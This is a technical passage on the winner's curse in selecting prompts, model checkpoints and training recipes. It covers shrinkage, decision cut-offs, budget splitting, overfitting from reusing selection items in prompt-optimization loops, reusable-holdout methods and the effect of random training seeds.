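Noise can be just as dominant in prompt experiments. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for testing prompt changes, estimates that the true effects of its changes had a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average standard error was 3.05%. After correction, a change measured with that error keeps about 28% of its distance from the mean effect.

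### Different families of candidates

Shrinking A and B towards the same 70% assumes that the number of items a prompt is tested on is unrelated to its quality. But teams often run a prompt on 1,000 items because it did well in a quick test. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a guide to these methods for economists, explains that the best prior for a candidate is the distribution of true values among candidates with the same standard error. If prompts that reach the longer test average 72%, B should shrink towards 72%, which strengthens the case for it.

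The same reasoning applies to any grouping the team could have made before seeing the scores, such as by training recipe or by whether a person or a model wrote the prompt. Suppose ten checkpoints come from an old recipe and average 69.5%, and ten come from a new recipe and average 71.0%. Within each recipe, the true spread and individual noise are the same as in the running example, so the correction keeps 54% of a checkpoint's lead over its recipe's average. The best old checkpoint scores 72.6%, which is corrected to 71.2%, and the best new one scores 72.4%, which is corrected to 71.8%. The new checkpoint is the better choice even though it scored lower.

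With ten scores in each family, the 1.5-point gap between the averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The new checkpoint is still the better choice if the true gap exceeds about 0.2 points, so the conclusion is fairly safe. With two or three candidates per family, the averages would be too noisy to rely on, and the team should also shrink them towards each other. If the team chose the families after seeing the scores, it could justify almost any winner.

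### When to replace the current model

A team that already has a working model can also keep it, for a gain of zero. To maximize expected accuracy, it should switch only if the candidate's posterior mean gain is positive.

Let μ be the average true gain of proposed changes, s their true spread, e the standard error of a measured gain and x the measured gain of this candidate. If the noise is independent, the rule is

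μ + h²(x − μ) > 0, where h² = s²/(s² + e²)

Solving for x gives x > μ − μ/h². Since 1/h² = 1 + e²/s², this simplifies to

x > −μe²/s²

Hu and Tang prove that this rule gives the largest expected improvement from a single decision when the team knows μ, s and e.

Suppose proposed changes make the model 1 point worse on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the standard error of a measured gain is 1.3 points. The cut-off is then 1 × 1.68/1, or about 1.7 points. A measured gain of 2.5 points exceeds it and has a posterior mean of 0.3 points. For the same measured gain, conditional likelihood, which uses no prior, estimated a loss of 1.7 points.

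If switching is worthwhile only when it improves accuracy by more than c points, the posterior mean gain must exceed c, and the cut-off becomes c + (c − μ)e²/s². In this example, setting c to half a point raises the cut-off from 1.7 points to 3.0. The cut-off rises by more than c because only part of any measured gain is likely to be real.

The cut-off depends heavily on the kind of change the team is testing. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs, a small Qwen model rewrote its own instructions for classifying questions. Its first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction improved accuracy by 5.6 points on average, with a true spread of 8.6. Later rewrites reduced accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. The table gives the cut-offs for a single proposal, assuming a noise variance of 0.15 per item, within the range they observed. The last column shows the gain needed to pass a one-sided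 5% significance test.

| Test items | First rewrite | Later rewrite | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −7.1 points | 17.5 points | 15.9 points |
| 64 | −1.8 points | 4.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 256 | −0.4 points | 1.1 points | 4.0 points |

The significance test has the same cut-off for both kinds of rewrite. With 256 items it is too strict for both, and with 16 items it is slightly too lenient for later rewrites. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) similarly finds the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05 much too conservative for a single online experiment. The best cut-off in its analysis corresponded to a one-sided p-value of 0.45.

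With a negative cut-off, the team accepts some changes that measured worse than the current model. This makes sense only if the team trusts its estimate of μ. The versions of the rule that Hu and Tang ran also required a positive measured gain.

With several candidates, the current model's luck affects every comparison, so no single cut-off on measured gain works. Suppose the best of 20 checkpoints gains 2.5 points, with μ still at −1. If the 20 average a loss of 1 point, as expected, the winner's posterior mean is a gain of 0.9 points. If they average a gain of 1 point, the current model was probably unlucky on these items, and the winner's posterior mean is a loss of 0.1 points. The team should switch only in the first case, although the winner's measured gain is the same in both.

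### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts study the same problem for choices such as investments, where each option's value has to be estimated. In 1984, Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a chosen option delivers and what the decision maker expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this surprise is negative on average for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

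A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reaches the same conclusion as the earlier argument from Jensen's inequality. Neither requires independent errors or a bell curve.

Smith and Winkler also calculated how the disappointment falls as options become more different, using three options with equally spaced true values and a standard error of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced their published figures, which were wrong.

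| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment, as published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The published figures match the excess over the best candidate, which leaves out the regret from sometimes choosing the wrong option. Anyone relying on them would have concluded too soon that a clear leader needs no correction.

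Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Shrinkage is one form of this. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse means people expect too much from their decisions, not that the decisions are bad. That is true when the options are equally uncertain, but when they aren't, as with prompts A and B, picking the highest estimate can also be a bad decision.

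### The objection about priors

The Bayesian remedy works only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get such a prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, add in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that selection arguably makes Bayesian estimates especially sensitive to the prior. They propose reducing this sensitivity by giving each experiment its own additional shrinkage factor.

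When candidates come from one population and their scores are equally precise, every prior leads to the same choice, so the objection applies only to the reported score. For prompts A and B, it also applies to the choice. If the team expects prompts to average 70%, it should choose B if it thinks the true spread is 3 points, but A if it thinks the spread is more than 8.2 points. With a spread of 3 points, it should switch to A if it expects prompts to average more than 73.4%, because B would then be reliably ordinary and A might be better.

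Ben-Haim's alternative replaces the prior with a requirement. The decision maker sets the lowest acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be off by the most standard errors and still meet it. If the team needs 70%, A's estimate can be off by 1.0 standard errors and B's by 2.9, so B is safer. B is the choice for any requirement below 73.4%, and A is the choice above that. However, the requirement may be just as hard to justify as the prior.

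A team that has scored many past prompts can estimate the prior from those scores, whereas an executive facing a one-off investment usually cannot. If the past prompts resemble the new ones, the objection is therefore weaker for prompts and checkpoints than for most decisions Smith and Winkler had in mind.

### Dividing an evaluation budget

The team could also test prompt A on another 950 items. This would have about an 18% chance of changing the choice, and would raise the expected accuracy of the chosen prompt by about 0.2 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the team could do with those evaluations, such as trying new prompts.

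For candidates that all answer the same items, the expected true lead of the winner over the average is

κ(K) × s²/√(s² + e²)

where e is now the individual noise. More candidates increase κ, but if the budget is fixed, they leave fewer items for each candidate and so increase e. The table divides 10,000 evaluations in different ways, with the average accuracy, true spread and per-item noise of the running example.

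| Candidates | Items each | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 71.3% | 71.1% | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 71.8% | 71.3% | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 500 | 72.5% | 71.4% | 1.2 points |
| 40 | 250 | 73.5% | 71.3% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 4.6 points |

The best split is about 20 candidates with 500 items each, though anything from 10 to 40 candidates does nearly as well. But the winner's score keeps rising as the team divides the budget among more candidates, so a team that judged its search by that score would test far too many candidates on far too few items.

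The best division also depends on how much the candidates truly differ. If the true spread were 3 points and the per-item noise stayed the same, the best division would be 80 to 100 candidates with 100 to 125 items each. If the spread were 0.3 points, it would be about 7 candidates with 1,400 items each.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* reports the same pattern for real prompts. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best split of the budget between prompts and items put almost all of it into items. On a task with room for improvement, adding more prompts kept helping, even though the pool behaved like only a few independent candidates. These results are compatible because prompts have little room to differ near the ceiling, and a low effective number of candidates can result from shared noise even when some prompts are truly better.

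The shape of the prior matters as well as its spread. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarizes a result about companies that test many product ideas. If a few ideas have exceptionally large effects, a company should divide its users equally among many small tests, since even a small test will usually detect such an effect. If exceptional ideas are very rare and users are scarce, putting all the users into one test can be better. Unlike a team choosing one checkpoint, these companies can launch every idea that does well.

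Real searches also use earlier results to generate new candidates, so under a fixed budget, testing each candidate on more items leaves fewer rounds of improvement. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt optimizer for budgets as small as 250 model calls. It uses 16 calls to measure how much the starting prompt's score varies from item to item, then tests each prompt on enough items to bring the standard error of its score down to about 10 points. With two new prompts per round, 250 calls allow 11 rounds at 10 items per prompt but only four at 25.

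Across five models and seven benchmarks, the prompts it found averaged 63.5% on held-out items, compared with 61.5% for the best of five other optimizers. The optimizers also differ in other ways, so the sizing rule may explain only part of that advantage. The rule also doesn't account for how much the candidate prompts truly differ, which, judging by the calculation above, matters as much as the noise.

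Direct evidence on how best to divide evaluations between candidates and items within such a search is weak. Hu and Tang divided 256 evaluations per round in several ways, from one candidate on 256 items to 16 candidates on 16 items each. The differences in final accuracy were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The team can test some candidates on more items than others. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* treats prompt selection as finding the best of several options within a fixed budget. Methods for that problem can test every prompt briefly, drop the weakest and use the remaining evaluations on the others. The prompts' scores then differ in precision, so the team should compare shrunk scores if it reconsiders a prompt it dropped early.

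## Selecting repeatedly on the same test items

The corrections so far assume that a team selects once, but a prompt optimizer or a self-improving system selects many times. In each round, it proposes changes to the current version, called the incumbent, scores them on a small set of items, and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent. The next round usually uses the same items.

Reusing test items lets earlier scores determine which candidates exist later. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that this can inflate scores even on a large test set. They generated data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 items, then combined the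 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, whereas the best of 10,000 random classifiers fixed in advance would have scored about 52%.

A lucky incumbent also stays hard to beat in later rounds, because new candidates are compared with its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In the running example, the winning checkpoint's score contains about 1.2 points of luck. A new checkpoint that is truly 1 point better but doesn't share that luck would beat the incumbent about 78% of the time on 500 fresh items, but only about 44% of the time on the original ones. If the new checkpoint is so similar that it benefits equally from the same items, the luck cancels and there is no lock-in.

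Each of the earlier corrections relies on something that reuse changes:

| Correction | What it assumes | What happens on reused items |
|---|---|---|
| Auction correction | The team fixes its K candidates before seeing any scores | Earlier scores shape the later candidates |
| Conditional likelihood | The result passed one known cut-off | The cut-off is the incumbent's lucky score, which changes with every accepted candidate |
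| Shrinkage | Errors in the measured gains average zero | The incumbent's luck pushes every gain in the same direction |
| Resampling | The pool of candidates is the same in every resample | With different items, the search would have produced different candidates |
| Held-out score | The items played no part in any choice | The items join the selection set as soon as a later round depends on them |

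### Twenty rounds on one set of items

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a study whose design and hypotheses they fixed before the first run. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, and wrote four new instructions. Under the simplest rule, which they call greedy, the system kept the best new instruction if it scored higher than the current one.

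The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school math). Each run used 16, 64 or 256 selection items, and the researchers measured true performance on 600 held-out items. The wrongly answered questions came from a separate pool, so the number of selection items affected only the scoring. The table gives averages, in points, over eight greedy runs. The gain is the held-out improvement over the first instruction.

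| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The drop in overestimation was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it was just short of significance. On Banking77, the score on 16 items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

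Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. They made no clear difference on GSM8K, where there was little improvement to find.

Much of the overstatement came from the first selection. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round were 9.1 points too high on average. In rounds 11 to 20, the incumbent's score was 13.6 points too high, after adjusting for the first instruction's luck on the same items. One reason the total did not grow faster is that the systems accepted few changes, about two per run with 16 items and five with 256.

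Hu and Tang got similar results when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 items, its score on those items rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 items, its score rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and its held-out accuracy by 4.6 and 2.0. These figures are averages over eight runs per setting. Hu and Tang added four of the eight after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

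### Does a lucky incumbent block real improvements?

If lock-in occurs, the measured gain of a change that beats an already selected incumbent should exceed its true gain by less than it would on fresh items. Hu and Tang found this at every set size. With 16 items, the excess was 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in their model of fresh items.

It is less clear that lock-in blocks useful changes. In exploratory runs with 256 items, the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items. The share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only to 16%, but most of these candidates led by less than 1.8 points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero with 600 items. The share that led by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, so the systems probably missed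 few large improvements.

Drawing new selection items every round prevents lock-in, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Over three runs on TREC with 64 items, the system accepted 33 changes with new items, compared with 16 when it reused the same ones. Its held-out gain was 14.4 points with new items and 21.3 with reused ones. Since most later rewrites made the instruction worse, an incumbent with a high score due to luck may have kept the system from accepting some bad changes. The evidence is weak because there were only three runs, and the runs with new items also produced fewer valid candidates per round.

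### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang ran the same check on two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, asks a language model to improve them based on their mistakes, and returns the prompt with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a list of instructions at the start and then searches among them. The table compares the gain on the validation set with the gain on 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs, with GEPA limited to 1,000 evaluations.

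| Optimizer and task | Apparent gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Apparent gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The results show that when the validation set is small, the scores GEPA uses to choose a prompt are a poor measure of progress. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

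The size of the validation set made little difference to the real gains from GEPA's prompts. With a budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts using 16 validation items but only 9 using 256, because the smaller set left more of the budget for new prompts. MIPROv2 searched almost the same list of instructions with either set, so a larger set could only improve the choice among them. The larger set raised MIPROv2's real gain on TREC by 5.6 points but required 16 times as many evaluations.

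GEPA also shows that a formula for a single selection can fail when a search reuses its items. After 2,250 evaluations with 16 items, GEPA's gain on TREC was overstated by 26.5 points. Hu and Tang's selection model, which treats the candidate pool as a single group, predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points. They note that GEPA had already used the validation set to build the pool.

### Comparing a gain with what chance would give

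Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, asked whether optimizers' gains are larger than luck alone would produce. They tested GEPA and SkillOpt on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. SkillOpt edits a document of advice for the model and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set.

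For the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, they estimated the effect of luck as follows:

1. Take the item-by-item differences between the selected prompt and the starting prompt, and subtract their average, so that there is no real gain.
2. Create as many artificial candidates as the optimizer tried, by resampling these differences and flipping their signs at random.
3. Record the largest gain among the artificial candidates.
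4. Repeat this 20,000 times.

| Optimizer and task | Items | Candidates | Gain on selection items | Median gain from chance | 95th percentile | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

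Only the last gain was larger than chance would usually produce, and only it clearly persisted on new items. SkillOpt's 6.0-point gain on MATH-500 was just as large, but it came from testing more candidates on fewer items.

The median gains from chance are almost exactly κ(K) standard errors, so this method, like the auction correction, assumes that the candidates are independent. It also doesn't account for how later candidates depend on earlier scores.

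A large gain on the selection set can also disappear for other reasons. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA's selection items and lost 3.2 on the held-out items. They did not calculate the gain expected from chance alone in this case, but 15.6 points is well above the 95th percentile of chance gains for the same task with DeepSeek. The starting score was 62.0% on the selection items, while the plain baseline scored 82.2% on the held-out items. That difference is too large to be chance with 100 items, so the two tests probably weren't measuring quite the same thing.

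### Stricter rules for accepting changes

A system could try to avoid accepting changes that score well by luck by requiring stronger evidence. Hu and Tang's preregistered study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules: a one-sided 5% significance test, a Bayesian threshold based on pilot runs, and select-then-confirm. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

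None of these methods beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian threshold produced a final held-out gain 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance did (95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher). Select-then-confirm produced a gain 1.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs and gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of improvement on TREC for the two models.

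The Bayesian threshold had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision in an exploratory test of single decisions on fresh items. Lock-in may explain why the advantage disappeared. If many changes are already rejected because the incumbent got a lucky score, a stricter rule mostly rejects more of the good ones.

### PACE's sequential test

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The test uses only items that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The system starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, for each of these items, bets half of what it has on the candidate. The money grows by half if the candidate got the item right and falls by half if it didn't. The system accepts the candidate once it has 20 units, and rejects it if the items run out first.

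If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the expected amount of money never exceeds 1 unit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. This limit covers every stopping point, so checking after each item doesn't increase the risk of a false acceptance.

Reaching 20 units takes at least eight wins, even without a loss, since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. Each loss takes almost two more wins to make up. In the running example, two checkpoints disagree on about 42 of the 500 items. If the candidate wins 27 of these and loses 15, it gains 2.4 points, but the system ends with only 1.7 units. To finish with at least 20, it would need about 30 wins and 12 losses, a gain of 3.6 points.

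Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their prompts, using the same 40 items to decide on each change and 120 fresh items to check the decisions. When no real improvement was possible, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on the fresh items. PACE made fewer than one change per run. In another experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction. PACE removed it and accepted no other change, but an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well. With a milder harmful instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 points and PACE gained 14 on average.

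As with an ordinary significance test, the 5% limit holds only for a candidate fixed in advance and scored on fresh items. Hu and Tang point out that a typical loop breaks both conditions. First, it scores several candidates and tests only the best, which has already won unusually many of its disagreements with the incumbent. With four independent candidates, none better than the incumbent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Second, earlier results on the same items helped determine both the incumbent and the candidate, so a candidate that is no better may not have an even chance of winning each disagreement. False acceptances become less likely if the incumbent did well on these items by luck, and more likely if the candidate has adapted to them.

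Shawn states that the guarantee covers each candidate, not the whole run, and relies on experiments to show that reusing the test items does little harm. Even if the guarantee held in every round, a system that tried 20 useless changes could accept one on average.

With very few items, a test of this kind may accept no changes. Hu and Tang tried a version with variable bets in 12 exploratory runs with 16 items, and it accepted none. It therefore missed the average gains of 9 to 16 points that greedy acceptance made on TREC, but it also avoided average losses of 4 to 5 points on Banking77.

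### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction in 2015. Instead of making it harder for a candidate to pass, they limited what an analyst can learn about the held-out items. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, sits between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can use the training set freely, and the algorithm answers each question about a classifier's accuracy as follows:

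1. Compare the classifier's score on the training set with its score on the held-out set.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data. Here, the noise makes the answers barely depend on any one test item, so the analyst can't tailor a classifier to the quirks of particular items.

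In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The threshold was 4 points, so an answer could be off by up to about that much.

The theoretical guarantee allows a huge number of questions, but the budget for detected overfitting must grow more slowly than the square of the number of held-out items. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points to this as a limitation. In practice, the number of held-out items required matters more. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing 100 answers to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 1.4 million held-out items, even with a budget of one. They did not intend these values for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer items.

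A team with 500 development items and 500 held-out items would have trouble even with the looser settings. The two scores for a checkpoint chosen in advance would differ by more than 4 points about one time in six because the items differ. Checkpoints share most of this noise, so an unlucky split could use up the budget on one candidate after another.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions in which participants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it shows the previous best. A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, which would be 1.3 points for two of the checkpoints.

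Exact scores can reveal enough about a test's answers to inflate later results. Suppose someone submits 1,000 random lists of answers to 500 yes-or-no questions, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The combined list would score about 79% on those questions, compared with about 57% for the best single list. It would still score 50% on any other questions. The Ladder reports a new score for very few random lists, so there is little to combine. When Blum and Hardt simulated this attack, the Ladder's final score was no more inflated than that of the best random submission.

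Replaying 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with the Ladder changed only a few positions in the top ten. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate, but not that it improves leaderboards.

The Ladder hides real improvements that are smaller than the margin, and its guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 500 items and 20 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula can't guarantee an error below about 39 points with 95% confidence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. A team that runs ten separate searches on the same items is in much the same position as a participant with ten accounts.

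Limiting feedback doesn't remove the luck in the winning score. In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, the model that wrote new instructions was not given the scores on the selection items. The only information it received about them was which instruction the system kept. The final scores were still much too high.

### The two methods in 2026

Shawn, Hu and Tang, and Giummarra and colleagues all cite the reusable holdout, but none of them tests it or the Ladder. Shawn argues that the usual remedies don't suit self-improving systems well because fresh labeled items are scarce, a fixed correction for multiple tests requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and a larger test set only delays the problem. A larger set may still be enough for a short run, since 256 items kept the overstatement to 5 points or less over Hu and Tang's 20 rounds.

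*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) builds on the idea of limited feedback. Its method, REUSE, tells the system only whether each change passed, and splits a single error allowance among all the tests that could arise from any history of decisions. Suppose a system tries one change per round for up to 20 rounds and stops after accepting three. Its decisions can lead to at most 1,350 different tests. If the team divides a 5% error allowance equally among them, the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is at most 5%, even though earlier decisions shape later candidates. However, in the running example, a change would need a measured gain of about 5.1 points to pass, compared with 2.1 for a single test.

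The same paper notes that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who check only whether a new result is well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

### An audit on 64 unused items

Hu and Tang's most practical remedy is to leave the loop unchanged and measure its progress separately. After 19 rounds, they scored the first instruction and the current one on 64 items never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a run with 16 selection items uses to score candidates.

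Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, while shrinkage cut the error to 10.7.

An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduced the error only to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred items. A small audit is also of little use when the selection set is already large. With 256 selection items, the uncorrected gain had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit.

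## Which part of a winner's luck disappears after selection

An audit on unused items measures how good one winner is. If the winner is a checkpoint, the team may also want to know whether the same training recipe would produce another checkpoint as good. A recipe is everything that determines a training run except the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights.

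Three kinds of luck can raise a checkpoint's score:

- Item luck: the test happened to contain questions that suit this checkpoint.
- Decoding luck: the checkpoint chooses its words partly at random, and more of its answers than usual came out right.
- Seed luck: the seed happened to produce better weights than the recipe usually does.

A selected checkpoint loses the luck it got from the test items and decoding when it is evaluated on new data, but it keeps the luck from its training seed because its weights are fixed. A recipe chosen for its best run loses all three kinds of luck when the team runs it again. Wang groups the training seed with decoding as "prediction noise", but they need separating here because a saved checkpoint keeps only the seed luck.

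### Twenty recipes with one run each

Suppose the team tries 20 recipes, trains each one once, and scores the 20 checkpoints on the same 500 items. The scores average 70.0%, and their variance of 1.84 and best score of 72.5% match the running example. The table divides that variance, and the winner's 2.5-point lead over the average, among four sources. The division is an assumption, but it keeps the earlier totals of 1.0 for real differences and 0.84 for individual noise.

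| Source | Variance | Part of the winner's lead | Kept by the checkpoint? | Kept by a new run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.25 | 0.3 points | Yes | Yes |
| Seed | 0.75 | 1.0 points | Yes | No |
| Decoding | 0.56 | 0.8 points | No | No |
| Items | 0.28 | 0.4 points | No | No |

The winning checkpoint has an expected true accuracy of 71.4%, but a new run of its recipe has an expected accuracy of only 70.3%.

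Resampling the test items can remove at most the 1.2 points due to items and decoding. It covers decoding because the checkpoint drew a separate answer for each item. It can't remove seed luck, because every resample contains the same 20 checkpoints. A checkpoint with a lucky seed scores higher on both the original and the resampled items, so the luck cancels when the method subtracts one score from the other. Fresh test items give an unbiased score for the checkpoint, but they don't remove seed luck either, so that score is still about 1 point too high as an estimate for the recipe.

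Running the winner again on the same 500 items removes even less of its luck. Its score would fall by about 0.8 points on average, and the luck from which items are in the test would remain.

To measure seed luck, the team has to train again. The average of three new runs would have a standard error of at least 0.7 points, more than twice the recipe's expected advantage of 0.3. The team needs those runs if it plans to reuse the recipe, for example on a larger model, but not if it only plans to use the saved checkpoint.

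The same distinction applies to 20 checkpoints from a single run. If the checkpoint from step 12,000 scores highest, the team can keep those weights. If the team instead decides that 12,000 steps is the right length and trains again, it loses whatever part of the advantage came from random variation between steps.

### Telling seed luck from item luck

Different seeds usually give different scores, but much of that variation may be luck on the particular test items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

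Each run had made its mistakes on a different selection of the difficult images, so the runs differed on the test while being almost equally good overall. To estimate how much the runs truly differ, Jordan uses

true variance = n/(n − 1) × (variance of the scores − Σvᵢ/n²)

where n is the number of items and vᵢ is the variance, across runs, of the result on item i. This is essentially the subtraction that gave the true spread of the 20 checkpoints. The table gives the results as standard deviations. BERT is a language model from 2018, which Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times in each size to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

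| Model | Spread on the test | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| BERT, base size | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT, large size | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Training the large BERT many times and keeping the best run would produce a better model, but doing this with the base version would mostly raise the score without improving the model.

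A recent competition entry shows how random seeds can distort a comparison of training recipes. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the one true statement out of three about a picture. The best of their ten submissions had an error rate of 3.5% on 1,000 items, but three new runs of the same recipe averaged 4.07%.

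With the first seed, more training data had also seemed to help, with errors falling from 4.9% with 2,000 examples to 3.5% with 2,600. With three new seeds per size, the average error rate at each of the four sizes was between 3.97% and 4.07%. One of the drops between sizes in the original series, of 1.0 percentage point, had a 95% interval that excluded zero, but that interval accounted only for variation in the choice of items, not in the seed.

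The winning model's advantage may also have been item luck. Runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 items. By Jordan's formula, that much disagreement would produce a spread of up to 0.3 to 0.4 points even if all the runs were equally good, and the observed spreads were 0.1 to 0.4 points. If the runs were equally good, the winner would lose its advantage on new items even without retraining.

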